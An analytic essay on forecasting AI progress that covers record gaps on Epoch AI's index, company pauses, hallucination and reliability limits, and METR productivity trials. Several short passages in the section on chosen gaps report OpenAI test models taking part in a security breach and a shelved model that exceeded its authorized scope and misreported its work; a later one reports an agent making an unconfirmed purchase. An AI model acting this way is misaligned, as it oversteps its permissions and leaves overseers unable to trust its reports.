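Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. The leaders after that, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

A newer list from Epoch AI gives the date and score of each record up to June 2026. With GPT-6 Astra (September 3) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9) added, the list has 18 gaps between records since Claude 3 Opus, averaging 55 days. The shortest was 16 days, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the longest was 104 days, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

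If records arrived at random at a steady average rate, the chance of a long gap would be:

chance that a gap lasts longer than T days = exp(−T ÷ average gap)

With an average gap of 55 days, about 19% of gaps would last more than 90 days and about 4% more than 180. A year would have nearly seven gaps on average, so even with steady progress, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one lasted more than 90 days.

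### Why the number of days can mislead

Companies respond to each other's model releases, so the timing isn't random. BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025) described reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sent staff a "code red" memo after Google released Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 followed 23 days after Gemini 3, and its Pro version took the record. Companies also release models on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on February 5, 2026, and only one of those models can hold the record.

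This makes the gaps more even than chance would. The formula predicts about four gaps shorter than 15 days and three or four longer than 90, but none were shorter than 15 days and only two were longer than 90. Long gaps are therefore rarer than the formula implies while companies are racing. But a company has less reason to hurry when its rivals have gone quiet, so very long gaps may be more common than it implies. The formula would produce a gap as long as GPT-4's only about once in 600 gaps.

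GPT-4's long lead coincided with slow progress. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so the year without a new record was not the start of a plateau.

Counting days also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. But Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and its analysis of how long leaders lasted still had GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead. Claude Fable 5 was ahead again on the September list. The wait for GPT-6 Astra was 86 days if Claude Fable 5's record counts and 133 days, the longest since GPT-4's, if it doesn't.

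Whether a three-month wait looks unusual depends on how large an improvement must be for a new record to count. If it must be at least two points above the last record that counted, there have been ten gaps since GPT-4o in May 2024. They averaged 91 days, and six lasted longer than 90 days.

### Using the gain over a year instead

The rise in the best score over the previous 12 months is a better measure than the length of a gap. A small new record resets the gap but adds little to the 12-month rise.

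| Date | Days since the last record | Rise in the best score over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2024 | 30 | 2.6 points |
| March 30, 2025 | 103 | 16.2 points |
| September 2, 2026 | 85 | 12.5 points |
| December 3, 2026 | 24 | About 21 points |

In June 2024, the latest record was only a month old, but the best model was barely better than GPT-4. In March 2025, nobody had set a record for over three months, yet the year's progress was well above average. The last row uses Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 and could change by a point or two when Epoch AI recalculates.

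Epoch AI's fit to the records since September 2024 shows a rise of 14 points a year and gives a 90% range for where the next record should fall on each date. For September 3, 2026, the range was 162.0 to 170.8. A yearly rise below about 7 points would mean the pace had halved. Even if progress stopped completely, the yearly rise would take about six months to fall from 14 points to 7, so the length of a gap is still useful as an earlier, weaker warning.

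### Gaps that companies chose

Several companies deliberately slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks that summer, after two models it was testing took part in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had also slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing, because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

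On August 31, Anthropic called for companies to coordinate on safety and the pace of development, and Amodei later publicly called for a slowdown. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" if it wasn't confident about safety. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while.

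In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

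The release dates barely show any of this. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the gaps between OpenAI's top models were 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released for everyday work. The last gap contains a shelved model, yet it is slightly shorter than the 77-day gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That earlier gap ended before the company slowed down in August, but outsiders looking only at dates would probably have mistaken it for the pause.

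A company could also blame safety for holding back a model that was simply weak. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are some evidence against that here. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 9 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at a command line. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but a company that had hit a limit would have had trouble improving on both tests within 11 weeks.

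Companies also hold back finished models without announcing a pause. The Indian Express reported that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The first had gone unreleased for at least three months when METR published its report on November 5. A gap of that length between public releases can occur while a company keeps finishing better models.

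### How long to wait

If "slow progress" means that records arrive half as often as before, then under the random model a gap of T days has a likelihood ratio of exp(T ÷ 2G) in favor of slow progress, where G is the previous average gap in days. G depends on what counts as a record and on who has paused.

OpenAI matters most because it set 13 of the 19 records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5.2. Other companies took an average of 101 days to beat each of those 13 records, and at most 216 days, for o3. So if OpenAI paused right after setting a record, the wait for a rival to beat it would be about twice as long as a normal gap, even if progress had not slowed.

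| Days without a record | Every record counts (average 55 days) | Only gains of two points count (average 91 days) | OpenAI has paused after a record (average 101 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 180 | 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 270 | 12 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 365 | 28 | 7 | 6 |

A likelihood ratio of 3 is a reasonable threshold for a noticeable change in a forecast. With no announced pause, reaching that ratio takes about four months without a new record, or six and a half months without a gain of two points. If OpenAI has paused, it takes a little over seven months. If all the leading companies pause together, the days of the pause shouldn't count, and the count should start again when training resumes.

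Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was so far above the earlier trend that Epoch AI's fitted line doesn't reach it until around mid-April 2027. A winter without a record would therefore be weak evidence that the old pace had slowed. It would be stronger evidence against METR's higher estimate for Anthropic of about 29 points a year, which would take the best score from 174 to about 184 by mid-March.

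### What to check in the meantime

The models just behind the leader can show whether progress has stopped everywhere. Between April 23 and September 2, 2026, the best score rose by only 0.8 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 161 and 162.5, as they might if every company had reached the same limit. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 149 in April to 155 in August, and GPT-6 Astra then beat those four by several points.

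Followers that keep improving show that the methods still work below the record, but the leader they are catching up with could be stuck. A follower passing the old record is more informative. Open-weight models give a rough idea of when to expect this, since Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. If open models reached the leaders' last score on time and then also stopped there, a shared technical limit would become more likely. If they passed it, the gap in the leaders' releases was probably a choice or a problem of their own.

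Costs can also keep falling while the top score stays flat, so a cheaper model that matches the record would show that progress hadn't stopped. Company data can show whether research has slowed along with releases. OpenAI's average researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, according to Infobae (2026). Research using AI was therefore growing quickly even though OpenAI had just shelved a model. Higher spending can only rule out a general halt, because it doesn't show that the research succeeded.

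### How a deliberate slowdown should change a timeline

The effect of a gap on a forecast depends on whether companies stopped releasing models or stopped training them. Holding back a finished model doesn't change when the ability exists, so it shouldn't move a forecast of the first SAR inside a company, though it should push back a forecast of public use. A training pause at one company delays that company, but it delays the first arrival anywhere only if the company was ahead or its rivals slow down too.

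An industry-wide pause delays the milestone by at most about its own length, as long as work resumes at the old pace. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a pause, an SAR has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of June 2027 and a 55% chance by the end of the year. If all relevant work stopped for six months in early 2027 and this delayed the milestone by the full six months, the year-end chance would fall to 35%. If the forecaster thinks such a stop is 30% likely, the overall year-end chance is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 35%, or 49%. The real delay would probably be shorter than the pause, because researchers could keep planning experiments and studying existing models.

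The index rises 14 points a year, so a two-week pause like OpenAI's holds it back by about half a point, far too little to change a forecast. Commercial pressure makes long pauses at single companies less likely. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Forecasters should still raise their estimate of the chance of a longer pause after each new incident.

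A forecaster should keep the same estimate of how fast the technology improves until training resumes and the new pace can be compared with the pace before the pause. If the companies had to stop repeatedly because more capable models kept exceeding their authorized scope, the cause would be an unsolved technical problem that limited how far companies could use their own models, rather than a temporary decision. The forecast should then move later for that reason as well.

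## Whether hallucination and unreliability set a ceiling

Some skeptics expect a limit that, unlike a company's pause, nobody can choose to end. They think language models will always make some mistakes, and that on long tasks there are too many chances for a mistake to ruin the result. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents with confidence, while unreliability means failing some of the time at work the model can do. Among tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always failed some, which shows a lack of ability, and sometimes failed others, which shows unreliability.

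### How small errors add up

If every step of a task has to go right and all steps are equally hard, the chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about half of its 69-step tasks, and one that does so 99.9% of the time completes about half of its 693-step tasks. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the tasks it can complete at that rate ten times longer, so errors set a ceiling on task length only if the error rate stops falling.

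Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has argued since 2023 that the hallucination rate of language models can't fall far enough to make them reliable. He reasons that a model writes one token at a time and each token has some chance of leaving the set of correct answers, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that language models make errors because they learn which words go together without building an explicit model of the world to check their statements against. He expects the errors to persist until developers add one.

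LeCun's calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. If a system catches and repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if the repair rate stays at 90%, the chance falls back to 37% at 1,000 steps. For task lengths to keep doubling at the same success rate, the share of errors left unrepaired has to keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, unless the steps themselves become more accurate.

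Models sometimes recover from errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably got it right by spelling the word out letter by letter, even though its much longer answer had more tokens that could go wrong.

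METR's data also don't fit the simplest version of the formula. If the error rate per unit of work were constant, a model's 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, and it would succeed on only 6% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. In METR's fitted curves, the ratio between the two horizons is usually five to ten, and the success rate at four times the 50% horizon is 25–30%. Recovery from errors may partly explain why success falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. The mix of tasks also contributes, because some long tasks are easy for AI and some short ones are hard, so errors could still accumulate within any one task.

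METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cites research suggesting that people fail at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. At the lower rate, a person would complete 100 such tasks without an error only 61% of the time. People still finish projects with thousands of steps because they test, review and correct their work. A ceiling on AI reliability matters to a forecast mainly if it is lower than the reliability people achieve this way.

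The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* tried to make that comparison. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to that of people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave the figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 36 minutes. The number is too sensitive to that assumption to support a forecast, though the post's estimate of when AI would match people moved only from early to late 2026.

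### Work without a clear right answer

Unreliability matters little when a program can check whether a result is correct. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will produce at least one correct result in five independent attempts about 99% of the time, and a test will identify it. Without a test, the user can't tell which results are correct, and the chance that all five are is only about 8%.

A reviewer of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* thought the most important question about a month-long task was whether it has a "test oracle", a way to check that the result is right. He expected models to succeed half the time within five years on tasks that have one, but saw a wide gap between tidy benchmarks and real work on tasks that don't. METR estimates that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly and hard to spot.

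METR's November tests of open-ended work showed that current models are weak at this kind of checking. Some mistakes also do harm before any check can run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### OpenAI's account of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains hallucination in two stages, neither of which requires a mysterious flaw in the technology.

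The errors begin in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore also sort well, so where sorting is impossible, falsehoods must follow. Leaving out some correction terms, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities match its training data, the bound is:

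rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

Birthdays show where the mistakes come from. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can know it only if the training text stated it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

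This leaves much less room for a universal ceiling than LeCun's argument does. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly, such as well-known books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. The bound also applies only to models whose probabilities match the data. For example, a system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

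Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 50% sure of an answer earns half a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. The model that is 50% sure would then lose four points on average by guessing. They want developers to add this rule to mainstream tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing.

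If models hallucinate because scoring rewards guesses over honest doubt, fixing the problem requires new scoring rather than a new kind of AI. Confident errors should fall once developers reward models for admitting doubt, even if the models know no more than before. That would help with long tasks, because an agent that flags a doubtful step gives a person or another model the chance to fix it. Web search helps only partly, since the old scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. The theory covers false statements, but it does not explain why an agent succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next.

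Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* fit the prediction. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, while correct answers hardly changed. The two models, both from 2025, differ in many ways, so this was not a controlled test.

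The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. Under the 90% rule, it would score −212 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −651, while a model that declined every question would score zero. Even with a penalty of only one point per wrong answer, the newer model would score slightly below zero.

### Agents across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier work had found free of errors. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also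 reworded the instructions, made 20% of tool calls fail and changed data formats.

Their overall score averages consistency across runs, robustness to such changes and predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but this score rose only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, stayed low even for the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

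The overall score understates progress in some respects. Most models already performed about as well with tool failures and format changes as without them, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. The consistency score also counts whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of computing, which matters more to an auditor than to a forecaster. An agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent, so a model loses consistency points when it starts to succeed some of the time.

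Outcome consistency does matter to a forecast, though, because it limits accuracy. For each task the researchers take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaging over the tasks gives the consistency score, C. It follows that:

average success rate ≤ (1 + √C) ÷ 2

If consistency (C) stayed at 0.8, average success could not exceed about 95%. Reaching 99% requires C of at least 0.96. Accuracy can therefore rise for years while consistency stays flat, but not indefinitely. The limit starts to matter when developers try to move from a useful assistant to an agent that works alone.

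The findings on confidence are the most relevant to error detection. Recent models, especially Claude models, report confidence that matches their average success rate much more closely than older models did. However, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. On GAIA they were not noticeably better, and some of the newest were worse. If that holds on other open-ended work, where catching errors matters most, the share of their own errors that agents catch may be rising slowly.

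*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests a less fundamental cause for some of the inconsistency. Clearer instructions made agents more reliable, but runs of the same well-specified task could still differ. The researchers suspected that agents choose a different plan each time and that some plans are more fragile than others. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that agents tended to pick the same kinds of action but in a different order. Developers might fix this inconsistency by having agents reuse plans that worked.

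The Princeton study uses only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and the researchers chose how to weight the score. It is modest evidence for slower progress, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.3.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success give a longer record. If unreliability were setting a ceiling, the 50% horizon would keep growing while the 80% horizon fell further behind. In late 2025 that seemed to be happening. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

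| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025, old task suite) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, old task suite) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 |

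In early 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed the split between the 50% and 80% series. One thought the 80% series had returned to its slower pace from before the surge in reinforcement learning. Others suspected that the 50% figures were noisy, and pointed out that some METR staff agreed.

The 80% horizon then rose from about half an hour to about 4 hours in roughly half a year. Part of that increase came from METR's larger task suite and from a March correction to the fitting method that tended to raise 80% horizons. The new suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Even after allowing for a factor of that size, the 80% horizon grew about sixfold between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

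Much of the apparent gap also came from the way METR fits its curves. When a strong model unexpectedly fails a few very easy tasks, the fit becomes flatter, which raises the 50% estimate and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, so the ratio dropped from about 10 to less than 4.5. The easy failures were real, and a skeptic can fairly count them as unreliability, but they show that the model occasionally fails tasks of any length, not that it is especially bad at two-hour tasks. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the fit and widen the gap.

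METR also compared ways of fitting the curves by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same slope, and so the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, about 5.2. METR's data are therefore not good evidence that the ratio has changed from model to model. METR calls the 50% and 80% trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them.

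A constant ratio means that reliability arrives late, rather than never. If horizons double every four months, these are the delays between a model doing a task half the time and a later one doing it more dependably:

| Success rate needed | Delay with one slope for all models | Delay with Claude Opus 4.6's own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 to 10 months | 13 to 14 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 21 months |
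| 98% | 27 months | 38 months |

The last row extrapolates the curve beyond what METR's tasks can support. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, however easy the task, and it predicted tasks left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve did. So the data can't rule out a ceiling at 99.5%. At that success rate per small task, an agent that never checked its work would complete a chain of 100 about 61% of the time, the same as the person in the earlier example.

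### What would lengthen a timeline

The pattern to look for is peak ability that keeps rising over several generations of models while reliability stays flat. A checkable version would be that the 50% horizon at least quadruples while the 80% horizon on the same tasks grows less than 1.5 times. Anyone applying it should first remove tasks that nobody could complete. If the chance of seeing this is 10% when progress is fast and 40% when it is slow, the likelihood ratio is 4. (Those two numbers are illustrative.)

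METR's public series does not show the pattern. The 50% horizon had only about doubled when the 80% horizon stalled in late 2025, and the stall ended within months. The Princeton results resemble the pattern on open-ended tasks, but they measure consistency rather than task length.

OpenAI's internal research tasks come closest to meeting the condition. On the earlier estimates, the 50% horizon on these tasks grew by a factor of about 2.6 between March and October 2026, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 1.2. If both rates continued, the data would meet the condition in January 2027. But if one in five of the tasks was impossible, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.3 and the condition already fails. The earlier ratio of about 1.5 for OpenAI's data covers this evidence, so a reader shouldn't count it again.

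The evidence on reliability roughly cancels out for a forecast of an Automated Coder, because the Princeton study points to slower progress and the growth of METR's 80% horizon to faster. Software is the field where tests catch errors most easily, so a coding agent can be unreliable and still be easy to supervise. An SAR depends more on choosing research directions, which are harder to check, so it should be delayed more if reliability stays flat.

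Forecasts of when AI will do most remote work are the most sensitive to unreliability. Much of that work has no test of whether it was done correctly, and some of it needs a success rate of 98%. A forecaster who dates that milestone by when the 50% horizon reaches a certain length should add two to three years for reliability at the current pace of progress, and more if the 80% horizon again grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

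## Reading trials in which AI slowed developers down

In a 2025 randomized trial, METR found that developers can lose more time checking and repairing an unreliable coding agent's work than the agent saves them. Gary Marcus called the result "shocking", and Fortune contrasted it with the claim that AI makes workplaces more efficient. The trial is strong evidence about the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about when AI will automate research.

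### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

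Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. On 136 tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes after other developers reviewed the code.

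Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The researchers estimated the effect with this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The forecast term corrects for difficulty, since the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that correction, tasks with AI took 34% longer than tasks without it. With the correction, β is about 0.17, which means they took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

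The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just rules out no effect. When Becker and colleagues also allowed for chance in which developers took part, the interval was somewhat wider. Other checks changed the estimate little. Timing tasks from screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from developers' reports on the same tasks, and developers who finished every assigned task still slowed down by 21%.

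### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear either way for ten. The five likely causes were:

- developers expected too much of AI and may have used it when it didn't help
- they already knew the code very well, and AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task
- the projects were large and complex
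- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd line had to stay

The researchers found little sign that cheating or outdated models explained the result. They were less sure whether developers' lack of practice with Cursor did. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, and AI seemed to speed that person up by about 25%. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks moves the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

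Becker and colleagues cautioned that their trial did not show that AI fails to help most software developers, or people in other fields. Some of the 16 developers in the trial probably did work faster with it. The trial also did not rule out that better use of the same tools, or much more practice with them, would help. The researchers thought that AI might soon speed up developers in this same setting, because agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a solution, though they left out tests and documentation.

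The trial mainly lowers the estimate of how much AI was helping developers in early 2025. A single trial can't measure how fast that help is growing, which matters more for timelines. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of slow progress would have been reasonable in July 2025, but it should be close to 1 now that newer evidence exists.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported these estimates:

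| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include the possibility of no effect. But the returning developers' estimate changed considerably from the first trial. If the true effect had not changed and the two estimates are independent, a difference that large would occur about one time in 40. The comparison is imperfect because the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

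METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some others. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

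An 18% cut in time is a speed-up of 1.22 times, but the tasks that developers held back could raise that figure. If AI would have done those tasks ten times faster, a rough calculation puts the true speed-up at about 1.34 times if they made up a tenth of developers' working hours, and about 1.66 times if they made up 30%. METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the smaller correction may be closer to the truth. Even the larger one leaves coding uplift far below the 20 times that Lifland and colleagues equate with an Automated Coder, though the developers were using the tools of late 2025.

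*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, looked for large gains hidden in the average. It found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The data therefore don't contain a small group with enormous gains, but developers who gain that much are the most likely to have refused to take part.

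### Felt speed and measured speed

In the first trial, developers believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush told Davison that the study could not fully explain the gap. One possibility is that AI makes the work feel easier, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

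People also count work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could check the public work of two people who claimed gains in value of ten times or more, and was confident that both had overstated them.

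These findings are a reason to discount self-reports, but the factor of 1.5 comes from 16 people using old tools and may not apply elsewhere. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated informal polls of Anthropic staff, with answers as high as 12 times, as very weak evidence.

### Field data from 2026

Field studies can follow people who would refuse to join a trial. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. In records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 merged pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

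Part of that rise would have happened without each developer's own use of AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave 1.14 and 1.18 times, and the 1.18 estimate was not statistically distinguishable from no gain, although the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The study did not assign AI at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company also had no limits on AI spending, which makes it a favorable case for finding gains.

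The extra output seems to have been real work. Pull requests got larger, features and bug fixes grew fastest, and longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about flat, and the share that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the small drop in the merge rate is weaker evidence that quality held up.

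Other data suggest that quality suffered elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes records from 22,000 developers at many companies. In these records, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further, from writing code to releasing software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. These are their estimates for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

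| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release, and more code doesn't substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI output can't replace human effort at all. To see what that implies, take one stage of production in which AI output and human effort have equal weight:

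output = (½ × AI output^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI output doubles and human effort stays the same, total output rises by 21%. Even if AI output grows without limit, total output rises by only 26%. These figures weight AI output and human effort equally, for illustration. The limit disappears once AI can do the human part too, so the estimate applies to today's division of labor and can't be used to predict how long that division will last.

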